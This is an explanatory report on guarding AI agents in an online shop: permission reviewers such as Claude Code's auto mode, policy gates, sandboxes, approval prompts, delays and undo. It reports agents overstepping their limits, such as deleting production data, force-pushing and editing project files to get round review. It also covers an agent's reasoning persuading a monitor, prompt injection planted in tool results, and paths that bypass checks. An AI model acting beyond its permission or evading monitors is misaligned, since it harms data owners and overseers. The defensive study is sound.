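| Configuration | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |

Most of the gain came from code. Code alone and the full gate differ by only two tasks, too few to show that the questions helped. With another agent, gpt-oss-120b, sending every change back without a check worked as well as the full gate, so part of the benefit may come simply from a second attempt.

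Results for the full gate were uneven. On telecom tasks, the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for all eight agents, by an average of 16.9 percentage points, but the gain disappeared when a different model simulated the customer. On airline tasks, four of six agents improved and two got worse. On BFCL, which tests tool use without a company policy, all nine agents improved by 0.1 to 9.6 points.

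JevAct improves an agent's work, but it is too permissive to protect money. After sending a change back twice, it lets the next proposal through without a check. If one of its functions crashes, it records no violation. It also relies on earlier tool results instead of fresh records, so it would miss the clerk's refund. In a separate test, 42 of 101 incorrect calls passed all of its questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not what the customer had asked for.

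The researchers refined the rules by running the generated code on recorded calls, showing the model the violations the code reported, and asking it to correct any mistakes. On new airline tasks, this cut false alarms from 11.3% of correct calls to 1.4%. The shop could draft its rules the same way, then have staff approve them and make the harness refuse any call that breaks one.

### Rules for tools that accept any command

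Rules are harder to write for a command-line tool than for a refund tool with three arguments, because a command-line tool accepts any text and the same destructive command can be written in many ways. *AgentTrust* applies 170 rules to commands, file operations and network operations. Before applying them, it reverses nine common ways of disguising a command, such as splitting it into pieces or writing it in numeric codes.

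Its rules classified 95.0% of 300 test cases correctly, with a false-positive rate of 2.3% and a false-negative rate of 5.4%. A simple list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 88.4% of the dangerous actions. On a second set of 630 cases, the false-negative rate was 6.4%, and 15.7% without the step that undoes disguises. Yang, the sole author, wrote the rules and the test cases, and added rules after some cases in the second set exposed gaps. The system would therefore probably miss more dangerous actions in practice.

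Adding a language model as a second judge reduced the false-negative rate on the first set to 0.8% but raised the false-positive rate to 9.0%. A company can choose which error to reduce based on what its agent could destroy.

By default, AgentTrust allows a command that matches none of its rules. LeanGuard instead refuses shell commands when it can't determine what they would do, as it did with 2,728 commands in its tests. Allowing unknown commands leaves dangerous gaps, but refusing them makes a command line nearly useless. The shop avoids this choice by giving its agent narrow tools.

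### Where to place the check

Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight options for placing a check, including having none. The lowest-level placement is the operating system's kernel, the core software that opens files, starts programs and makes network connections.

| Placement | What it can inspect | Paths always checked |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Nothing | 0 |
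| Gateway for remote tools | Contents of the calls that pass through it | 1 |
| Gateway for remote tools, direct network connections blocked | The same | 1 |
| Gateway for all tool servers, direct network connections blocked | The same | 3 |
| Harness's own permission system | Tool name, arguments and session | 5 |
| Harness permissions and a gateway | Both of these sets of information | 5 |
| Policy engine inside the harness | Argument values, but not the tool name or session | 5 |
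| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history | 13 |

The kernel covers the most paths but has the least information about what an action means. It can detect that a program connected to the payment service, but not that the program was refunding €80 on the wrong order. It also records activity from programs unrelated to the agent.

Five paths bypass every placement above the kernel:

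- A tool's own code opens a file or network connection directly.
- The agent's code contacts a helper program on the same machine, which acts for it.
- The agent hands a job to a scheduler that runs it later.
- A program that the agent started keeps running after the tool call has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back into the harness.

Combining a gateway with harness permissions gives a check more information but closes none of these paths. Even a kernel check catches the scheduled job only if the check monitors the operations the job eventually performs.

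Most of this comes from analysing the designs. The test ran 15 scripted actions without a language model and covered only four of the 15 paths. The results matched the predictions for those four paths, but they also showed that a product can cover less than its position allows. ActPlane, the kernel-level product tested, missed eight of the 15 actions, including all seven tool calls. The study didn't measure whether a check makes the right decision about an action it detects.

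The shop can enforce the essential limits on refunds in the payment service, because every refund goes through it, whichever path the request took. The gateway or harness can then check the conditions that depend on the conversation or the login session. If the shop later lets its agent run code, it will need to re-examine the other paths.

### Credentials, environments and sandboxes

The payment service can enforce a limit only if the agent's credential carries one. PocketOS's token was valid for every operation, so Railway's system accepted the deletion. For DTap, Sankar and colleagues defined much narrower permissions, each specifying the user, the record, the operation, the destination, the maximum amount and the period of validity. At the start of each conversation, the shop could issue a credential that allows refunds only on the signed-in customer's orders, up to €180 in total, and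 expires after ten minutes. The harness should keep the credential out of any text or file that the model can read.

A short credential lifetime stops somebody from using a leaked credential the next day. It does little against an agent that makes a mistake while the credential is valid, since the agent can make thousands of calls in ten minutes. The limits on amount and records therefore matter more than the expiry time.

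Separate environments protect against an agent that mistakes a live system for a test copy. The shop's test version should have its own database, its own customers and a payment account that can't move real money. Its credentials should fail on the live system, so that an agent using them can't act there even if it believes it is in the test version.

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the agent's software can reach. Its limits also apply to actions that bypass the gateway. When Toyoda and colleagues blocked all direct network connections, both of the workload's attempts to make one failed, although neither had been checked against a policy.

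The restrictions need testing before anyone relies on them, because a misconfigured sandbox can look the same as a working one. Toyoda and colleagues begin every run with an action that the check must refuse, and continue only if the check refuses it. The same precaution would suit a sandbox. Before the agent starts, a script could try to reach a forbidden address and cancel the job if it gets through.

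A sandbox can't check what the agent sends through a permitted connection. *AgentTrust* gives the example of an agent that sends out a customer database over an allowed web connection without leaving its sandbox. The sandbox for the shop's agent has to allow emails to customers, so only the limit on order lookups prevents the agent from emailing one customer's address to another.

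## Approval of single actions by a second model or a person

The shop's agent may deactivate an account if the signed-in customer asked for it. Code can confirm who is signed in, but it can't determine whether "I'm fed up with this account, can you sort it out?" counts as asking. That requires a judgment about the conversation, made by either a clerk or a second model whose only job is to allow or block the agent's proposed actions.

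Claude Code originally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a second model makes most of those decisions. Anthropic described the design in March 2026 and made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

### How auto mode decides

A proposed action passes through up to four steps:

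1. **Allowlist.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, run without review. So do commands that the user has already allowed with a narrow rule.
2. **Project files.** Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because developers normally keep earlier versions and can inspect the changes later.
3. **Fast filter.** Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the second model. It answers only yes or no to the question of whether to block, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
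4. **Reasoning.** If the filter's answer is yes, the model reads the same material again and reasons step by step before it makes the final decision.

As in Anthropic's two-stage screening for help with weapons, the slow step runs only on the few cases that the fast one flags.

Many users have broad rules left over from manual approval, such as one that allows any Python script. Auto mode ignores these rules, because a Python script can do almost anything and the rule would let it run without the second model checking it.

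The second model is instructed to judge what a command would do, however the agent has wrapped it, and to treat everything the agent chose by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch of them, and asking "can we fix this?" doesn't authorize a fix. More than twenty rules list what to block, such as mass deletion, switching off logs and searching for passwords. Companies can edit the rules and name the systems they trust. According to Anthropic's documentation, only the working folder and the project's own remote copies are trusted by default.

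### What the second model is not shown

The second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Software removes the agent's explanations and the results of its tools.

Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision. Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded one of Anthropic's monitors during the incidents described earlier. Anthropic also removes tool results, because attackers can plant instructions in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to send passwords to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to do so. The second model never receives the file, but it can still detect that the agent is sending passwords to an outsider and that the user didn't ask for this.

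A second model that reviews actions without seeing the agent's explanations or tool results can't check where the agent got its facts. If the user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job number or guessed it. But when Anthropic showed the reviewer the explanations and tool results, it became worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic hid these and the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest overeager actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

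Anthropic has since begun giving the second model some facts that software collects directly. These include the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code. The shop can likewise give its reviewer the customer's messages, the proposed call and a few facts from the live database, and leave out everything the agent wrote.

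A reviewer of this kind checks whether the user consented to an action, not whether the action is wise. In the tests in *Ajar* (2026), auto mode allowed every call that the user's own message had asked for. That is mostly reasonable for a developer working on their own files, though Anthropic designed the reviewer to make an exception and never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders. But a shop's customer has no authority over the shop's money, so the refund rule has to stay in code.

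### What the agent gets back after a refusal

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal as the tool's result, along with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent then carries on, so a false alarm usually adds one more attempt. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user. If it is running with nobody present, it ends the process.

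Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, studied how much the wording of a refusal matters. Their guard can answer "proceed", "refuse" or "update". An "update" includes a written explanation of which part of the plan is unsafe, and the agent revises the plan and resubmits it. They compared this guard with an earlier one that only rates how risky a step is. In the tests below, an attacker had planted instructions in tool results.

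| Agent | Guard | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Risk rating | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Written advice | 6.1% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | Risk rating | 3.5% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | Written advice | 11.4% | 72.8% |

With written advice, the agents completed much more legitimate work, especially the weaker agent, but more attacks also succeeded. Sun and colleagues trained their guard for this job, so some of the gain may come from the training rather than the advice. The trade-off looks good for an online shop because the refund rule runs again on every attempt. When the reviewer blocks a deactivation, it can give the agent a useful next step by returning "The customer has not asked to deactivate the account. Ask whether she wants to."

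### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its own employees' work and on 52 real cases in which the agent had been overeager.

| | Good actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 calls, but it also clears some dangerous actions that the filter had caught. That trade-off is probably right for a coding agent that makes hundreds of calls an hour, but it may be wrong for a rare and serious action. If a shop's agent proposed 20 deactivations a day and the filter's rate carried over, the filter alone would wrongly stop fewer than two of them, and a clerk could easily review those.

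The 17% is nine misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate is probably somewhere between 9% and 30%. If it were 30%, a sample of 52 would contain nine misses or fewer about 3% of the time. If it were 9%, a sample would contain nine or more about 4% of the time. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

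In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had identified the danger but treated vague consent as consent to the specific action. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history. The user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

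The shop has the same problem with the customer who wants her account "sorted out", but it can ask her, which is easier than writing better instructions. If the harness shows her a button labelled "Deactivate my account" and records the click, ordinary code can check for her consent, and no model or person has to interpret her message.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

An independent test produced a far higher miss rate. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, delete stored files or delete branches. The user's general aim is clear in every request, but the exact targets often are not. One request names a single job, for example, and another refers to "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets. The test environment also contains similar items that the agent must leave alone,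 such as a colleague's job for the same ticket.

The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them were outside the permitted scope. Auto mode let 115 of those through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions.

Part of the difference from 17% comes from actions that the second model never saw. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the project file that listed them, which had the same effect. Edits to project files skip the review, so all 51 harmful ones went through. A designer who exempts a tool from review should ask what else the agent could do with it. The second model also missed 64 of the 91 harmful actions it did review, or 70.3%.

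The cases were also much harder than everyday ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so they warn against comparing their figure directly with Anthropic's.

The most convincing explanation for the second model's poor performance on the cases it saw is that most out-of-scope actions broke unstated rules. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report this in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, after repeating the test in November with current software. The reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code missed 54%, 93% and 80% of the out-of-scope actions, and none blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. But 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks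 the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only that user's files, but the request doesn't mention whose files they are.

Yang and colleagues then added one statement of the permitted scope to each request and had the reviewers judge the same actions again. The table covers the same three products. Its first column differs slightly from the rates above because the reviewers' answers vary between runs.

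| Reviewer | Missed, original request | Missed, scope stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell at once, which changing a threshold can't achieve. A stronger model did not have this effect. For Codex and Qwen Code, it missed at least as many actions as the standard model. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer any of the detailed questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. For the same reason, Claude Code blocked 134 of 224 harmless actions in another set of tasks, up from 23 with the standard model.

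Tool results helped the reviewer only when the request also stated the scope. Across ten model settings, the average miss rate was 58% with the standard information and 62% with the tool results added. When the request stated the scope, adding the tool results cut the miss rate from 9% to 2%. For example, learning that a file belongs to a colleague helps a reviewer only if the reviewer also knows that colleagues' files are off limits.

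Stating the scope worked even better on the agents, none of which proposed a forbidden action in 384 reruns with the statement in the request. Qu and colleagues likewise found that Claude Code stayed within limits spelled out in its prompt. But Yang and colleagues took their statements from the answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, whereas a real user in a hurry will leave things out. The shop is better placed because its designer can write the scope once for each tool. For deactivation, it could be "Only the signed-in customer's account, and only after she has confirmed that she wants it deactivated."

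Some misses remained even when the scope was stated. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorized an action and how much harm it could do. It approved 16 of the 30 medium-risk actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually because the harm looked small or reversible. A designer should therefore have the reviewer block any action that lacks permission, however mild its effects.

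### How well people review single commands

Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's March article and 97% according to the August one. Most commands are harmless, so a high acceptance rate is not a fault in itself. But after many prompts that turned out to be fine, people stop examining them, which is known as approval fatigue.

To measure the effect, Anthropic had a research company run coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

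From Anthropic's figures it is possible to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers stopped only six of those. Requiring approval from both for every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Adding a tired human reviewer after a good automated one may therefore provide almost no extra protection.

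Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one planted command, so this comparison is between different people, and those who had already reached 50 prompts may have clicked through them faster from the start. Given the size of the drop, fatigue is still the likelier explanation for most of it.

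The study has other limits. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and a developer might check a command more carefully if it targeted a real database. The planted command was also unrelated to anything the tester wanted. This favors a reviewer that compares actions with requests, and AmPermBench shows that such a reviewer does much worse when the forbidden action closely resembles the permitted one. Finally, the comparison counts only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

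Anthropic also offers some evidence from real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may do riskier work. In a test by an outside firm, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of that result. Willison, an independent developer, wrote that he would like more independent confirmation.

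An automated reviewer probably outperforms a person who has been clicking through prompts for an hour, but the evidence doesn't show by how much in any particular workplace. The 13.6% in the shop's earlier cost calculations is therefore a placeholder until the shop measures its own clerks.

Users also turn off the prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with every permission prompt switched off. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found that 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval during the work. They also observed that no product left the decision to a model, which is no longer true now that auto mode has spread. They describe how each click on "always allow" widens an agent's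 permissions and nothing narrows them again. They argue that people can't be taken out of these decisions, because only the user knows what the user meant. The results of Yang and colleagues support this argument, but also suggest that the user can supply that information once, in advance, instead of at every command.

Claude Code can present a plan for the whole task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of prompts to approve a single action. A plan describes the intended result in ordinary language while the user is thinking about the task, whereas a single prompt shows one technical step and interrupts something else. Rejecting a plan often means only that the user wanted a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers people catch, but it does show that they read plans and are willing to reject them.

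### Approvals by people who do not program

A shop's clerks have more in common with the participants in another August 2026 study than with developers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

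Participants in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let some actions run and sent the rest to the participant. In the third, participants first wrote a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| Method | Participants | Average number of prompts | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when asked |
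|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Automated review first | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The rules gave the least protection, mainly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask". They were therefore asked about most of the overreaching actions, and they approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The clearest example is private information, where 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", although a "never" rule would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones. Their choice was understandable, because they didn't know what requests were coming.

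It is less clear why they then approved more than the other groups. The "never" rules had already removed some actions that careful participants would have refused, which raises the approval rate among the rest. That can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach in this group went ahead, compared with 40% when participants were asked to approve each action. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions. The study wasn't designed to find out, and participants with rules felt no less in control than the others.

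In Yan's study, unlike Anthropic's, automated review did slightly worse than approval of every action, mainly because the participants made the final decision. Yan's automated reviewer sent all seven cases of overreach to the participants, who approved almost half of them. In Anthropic's study, the reviewer's decision to block was final. Had Yan's reviewer blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all seven cases, along with three of the 11 necessary actions.

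People also did much better in Yan's study, blocking 60% of the overreach, while Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, the prompts named the amount or the recipient in plain words, and more than a third of the actions deserved a refusal. Any of these could explain the difference. The two studies also count different things as errors. Yan's study counts accepting an unsolicited lounge pass as an error, though someone who read the offer might sensibly accept it, whereas nobody wants a dangerous command. A clerk has less freedom to accept such offers than Yan's participants did, because the money and the accounts belong to other people.

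The sample was small, nothing real was at stake, and after correction for multiple comparisons only the gap between the rules and full approval remains statistically reliable. The four categories were also very broad. A narrower rule, such as "allow purchases up to $20 for this trip", might have settled more cases in advance. The shop's limits, such as €180 for an unattended refund, are narrower in this way, and its designer has more time to think about them than participants had in the 11-minute study.

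### When to ask a person, and what to show

These results give the shop good reasons to ask for approval rarely. Every unnecessary prompt makes the next one less likely to be read carefully, so code should settle whatever it can before a clerk sees anything. If a refund fails the refund rule because the order belongs to someone else, a clerk shouldn't be able to approve it. A person should get the cases where the records are correct but the right answer is still uncertain.

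When the shop asks a clerk for approval, it should ask about the result of the whole task. Suppose a customer wants to return four items from two orders, exchange a fifth and close her account. The agent might need nine tool calls. A clerk who approves them one at a time may allow a refund as store credit and then, three prompts later, the account closure that wipes out the credit. The conflict is easy to see on a single page that shows what the customer will have at the end. The harness then has to hold the agent to the approved plan and request approval again if a later call differs from it.

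The prompt also needs evidence of what the action will do, because a reviewer cannot always tell from the command alone. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another, someone has written the settings so that it also deletes the source code.

Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the agent's working environment, then gives the reviewer, a language model, a short report of the effects. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves and otherwise restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks with a hidden danger and 102 harmless counterparts with the same request and command.

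| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without evidence of a command's effects, the reviewing model could avoid approving dangerous commands only by flagging everything. With predicted effects, it approved even fewer dangerous commands but flagged just as many harmless ones. With observed effects, it could tell most of the dangerous commands from their harmless twins. The method works only for effects that stay inside the sealed copy, so it can't rehearse a bank transfer or an email. Nobody has shown that a clerk would benefit as much as the model did. The shop doesn't need a rehearsal to describe an account closure, though, because a database query can list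 the orders, credit and returns that would disappear with the account.

The prompt should also state the belief on which the action depends, since that is what the approver can usefully check. For PocketOS, that belief would have been that no live system used the storage volume. A developer may well approve "delete volume?" but probably wouldn't approve "the agent assumes that this volume holds only test data; last customer booking written 40 seconds ago". As with auto mode, software should collect these facts from the records, because a mistaken agent would write a confident case for its own action.

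Finally, the shop has to decide what happens if nobody answers an approval request. Silence must never count as approval. Usually the harness should leave things as they are and tell the customer that the request is waiting. But doing nothing can be harmful. If a customer reports that a stranger is using her account, the safe default is to lock it, and staff can unlock it in the morning.

### Two approval prompts for an account closure

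The shop's agent can't erase an account itself, so it files a request with staff. Here is a poor version of what the clerk might see:

```
The agent requests permission to run:
close_account(customer_id=20417, mode="erase")

Reason: The customer asked for closure. All checks passed.

[Allow]    [Always allow]    [Deny]
```

The clerk can't tell from this request who the customer is, what she wrote or what she would lose. The agent wrote the stated reason itself, and "all checks passed" discourages the clerk from looking further. One hurried click on "Always allow" would approve every later closure. To review the request properly, the clerk would have to open three other screens, and few people would keep doing that after fifty such prompts.

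A better version costs the clerk less effort:

```
Erase Maria Keller's account today?

She wrote at 14:02, signed in:
"Please delete my account and everything you have on me."

If you erase the customer's account today, six years of order history disappear, she loses €35 of store credit, and she can no longer return order 52210 online (boots, €60, arriving Thursday). Nobody can restore the account.

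This request assumes that:
- The account is hers.                       Confirmed by login
- She wants it erased today, without the
  usual month's wait.                        NOT CONFIRMED
- She knows about the credit and the boots.  NOT CONFIRMED

[Ask her about the points not confirmed]
[Deactivate now and erase in a month]
[Erase today]
[Refuse and explain why]

If nobody answers by 17:00 tomorrow, the account stays open
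and she gets a message that her request is still waiting.
```

The designer writes the list of assumptions once for this tool, and software fills in the rest from the login session and the live records. None of the text comes from the agent. The customer's words appear exactly as she typed them, so the clerk can see that she asked for deletion but said nothing about timing. Each button is labeled with what it does, and none is selected in advance.

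In this case the clerk should choose the first button, but the harness could have made that click unnecessary. When the customer can confirm an assumption, the harness can ask her to confirm it before sending anything to staff. Many customers will spend the credit first or accept the month's wait, so their requests won't need a clerk. The requests that still reach a clerk will either have every line confirmed or include a line that only a person can settle.

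## Delay, undo and limits on damage

A wrong action can pass every check if the records look right, the second model allows the call, and a tired clerk approves it. The harm then depends on how soon the action becomes final, whether anyone kept a usable copy of the earlier state, and how much the agent can do before somebody stops it. The shop has to settle all three in advance, because a deletion destroys the information needed to reverse it.

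### Keeping an action unfinished

An action is easiest to reverse before it is complete. For example, an email saved as a draft can be deleted before anyone receives it. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, has a similar feature for technical work called "staged changes". According to Abdelwahab, it collects edits to a project and shows the user what they would alter. The edits take effect only when the user deploys them, and the user can discard individual edits first.

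| Method | If nobody intervenes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Draft or staged change | Nothing takes effect | Somebody approves it without reading it |
| Delayed execution | The action runs at the deadline | Nobody notices the mistake in time |
| Soft deletion | Software hides the data now and erases them later | Nobody notices in time, or the agent can also empty the trash |
| Snapshot (a copy of the state at one moment) | The copy remains until it expires | The same command deletes the copy |
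| Backup in a separate account | The copy remains until it expires | Nobody has ever tried to restore it |

Drafts suit rare and serious actions, since nothing happens if no one responds. When actions are frequent, delayed execution is a better fit because staff have to act only when something is wrong.

A delay only helps if somebody notices the mistake before it ends. Soft deletion makes this more likely because it hides the data immediately, so their owner will probably complain. If a wrongly closed account kept working until its data were erased, the customer would have no reason to complain until it was too late.

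Refunds are harder, because a customer who receives money by mistake may never mention it. Holding refunds overnight would achieve little unless somebody also checked them for errors. The shop could use the night to compare the day's refunds with the warehouse's record of returned goods and pay only those that match, but honest customers would then wait a day for their money.

### Railway's two routes to deletion

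When PocketOS lost its data, the 48-hour wait in Railway's dashboard did not apply to Railway's API, because the two had developed for different users. The dashboard had confirmations and an undo because people click the wrong button. The API served deployment scripts, so it simply carried out the commands a program sent after signing in. This is reasonable when a programmer has written and tested the commands beforehand, but an agent using the API generates its commands as it works.

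Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that volume deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours, so that a runaway script or an agent acting beyond its instructions can't delete data with a single request. Abdelwahab reports that the old command had also removed the database's links to its backups, which made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too.

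A 48-hour delay can be too short over a weekend. If an agent deletes a volume at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the deletion becomes final at 6 p.m. on Sunday, before most office staff return, so the owner needs an alert that reaches somebody at the weekend. The credential the agent uses to request a deletion should also not allow it to shorten the wait, or an agent trying to free up space could skip the delay.

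Other companies probably also have several ways to carry out the same action, some with a delay and some without. The shop's staff may close accounts through a web page that waits a month before erasing them, while an old maintenance script erases them immediately. Putting the delay in the service that stores the accounts applies it to every route, including any that nobody remembered to list.

The shop needs backups as well as a delay. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that deleted a database together with its snapshots. Madden writes for Prisma, a maker of database software, and blames such losses on tools more than on agents. A backup offers little protection if the key that can delete the database can also delete the backup. The shop's backups should be in a separate account, and the live system should be able to add new copies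 there but not remove old ones. Somebody should restore a copy to an empty server about once a month to confirm that it works. A backup also lacks any data added since it was made. If the shop copies its database at 1 a.m. and loses it at 6 p.m., it loses 17 hours of orders.

### Tools with a built-in reverse

*CoAgent* describes software that lets several agents work on the same system at once, which sometimes requires undoing one agent's changes. Each tool that makes a reversible change has three parts. "Prepare" first saves whatever a reversal would need, "exec" makes the change, and "reverse" is a self-contained script that restores the earlier state.

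For a command that deletes a database, "prepare" copies the database's structure and all its rows, "exec" deletes the database, and "reverse" rebuilds it from the copy. No script could rebuild it without that copy. *CoAgent* erases the copy once the agent's session is finally accepted. This is sensible for its purpose but too early for a shop, where a customer may not notice a mistake for a week.

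A separate agent, which could read the system but was forbidden to change it, built tools on request during 71 maintenance tasks on a cluster of servers. It ended with 25 tools. Twelve of them changed something, and all 12 had a reverse that the software could execute. This is encouraging, but the system was a favourable case. For instance, a change to the number of running copies of a program can be reversed by setting the old number again. A reverse script may also run without restoring all of the earlier state.

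*CoAgent* marks emails and payments as unrecoverable. Its software assigns the agents an order at the start and holds an unrecoverable call until every agent earlier in that order has finished. No earlier agent can then change the facts behind a payment. But the wait doesn't stop a payment that the agent was wrong to make.

### A shop order as a saga

One reverse action is enough to undo one change, but an order often involves several changes. *CoAgent* borrows its approach from sagas, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described in 1987. If a saga can't be completed, software runs the reverse actions, called compensations, for the finished steps, starting with the most recent.

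Suppose a customer exchanges a torn €80 jacket for a €100 coat. All the details are invented.

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the coat in the warehouse | Release it |
| 2 | Charge the €20 difference | Refund €20 |
| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel before collection, for a €4 fee |
| 4 | Email the customer that the coat will arrive on Thursday | None, though a correction can follow |

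If the courier doesn't serve her address, step 3 fails, and the harness refunds the €20 before releasing the coat. If it released the coat first, somebody else could buy it, and if the refund then failed, the customer would have paid for a coat that the shop no longer had.

The email comes last because nothing can unsend it. By then every other step that might fail has succeeded, so the email's promise is likely to be kept. If the email fails to send, the harness should send it again instead of cancelling a good order.

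A saga can have only one last step, however. If the shop also sews the customer's initials into the coat, the order has two steps that can't be reversed, and one has to run while the other might still fail. The shop should confirm everything it can before the first of these steps, and after that try to complete the order instead of undoing it.

Compensations can fail as well. If the payment service is down when the harness tries to return the €20, the harness needs a record of which steps are complete. It should retry with the same idempotency key and pass the case to staff if the retries keep failing.

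Sagas were designed for jobs that fail partway, not for agents that act on a wrong belief. If the agent picks a coat in the wrong size, every step succeeds and nothing triggers the compensations. A clerk who notices an hour later can still run them: the shop pays the €4 fee, returns the €20, releases the coat and sends a correction. If the clerk notices on Wednesday, when the coat is already in a van, the shop can no longer cancel and has to pay for a return. The harness should therefore store a deadline with each compensation.

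### When restoring the old state destroys newer work

The earlier state may no longer be the right one to return to. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small text files. An agent edited a file, and in some cases someone else edited it afterwards. Software then tried to undo the agent's edit in one of three ways. The first restored the whole file from a saved copy. The second did so only if nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, called a three-way merge, compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and tried to remove only the agent's change.

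| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restored | Restored | Restored |
| A person edited another paragraph | Person's work lost | Left alone for someone to resolve | Agent's edit removed, person's work kept |
| A person edited the same line | Person's work lost | Left alone for someone to resolve | Left alone for someone to resolve |

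Each result was the same for all four files. The simplest method always restored the original text, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that compared the file only with its earlier version.

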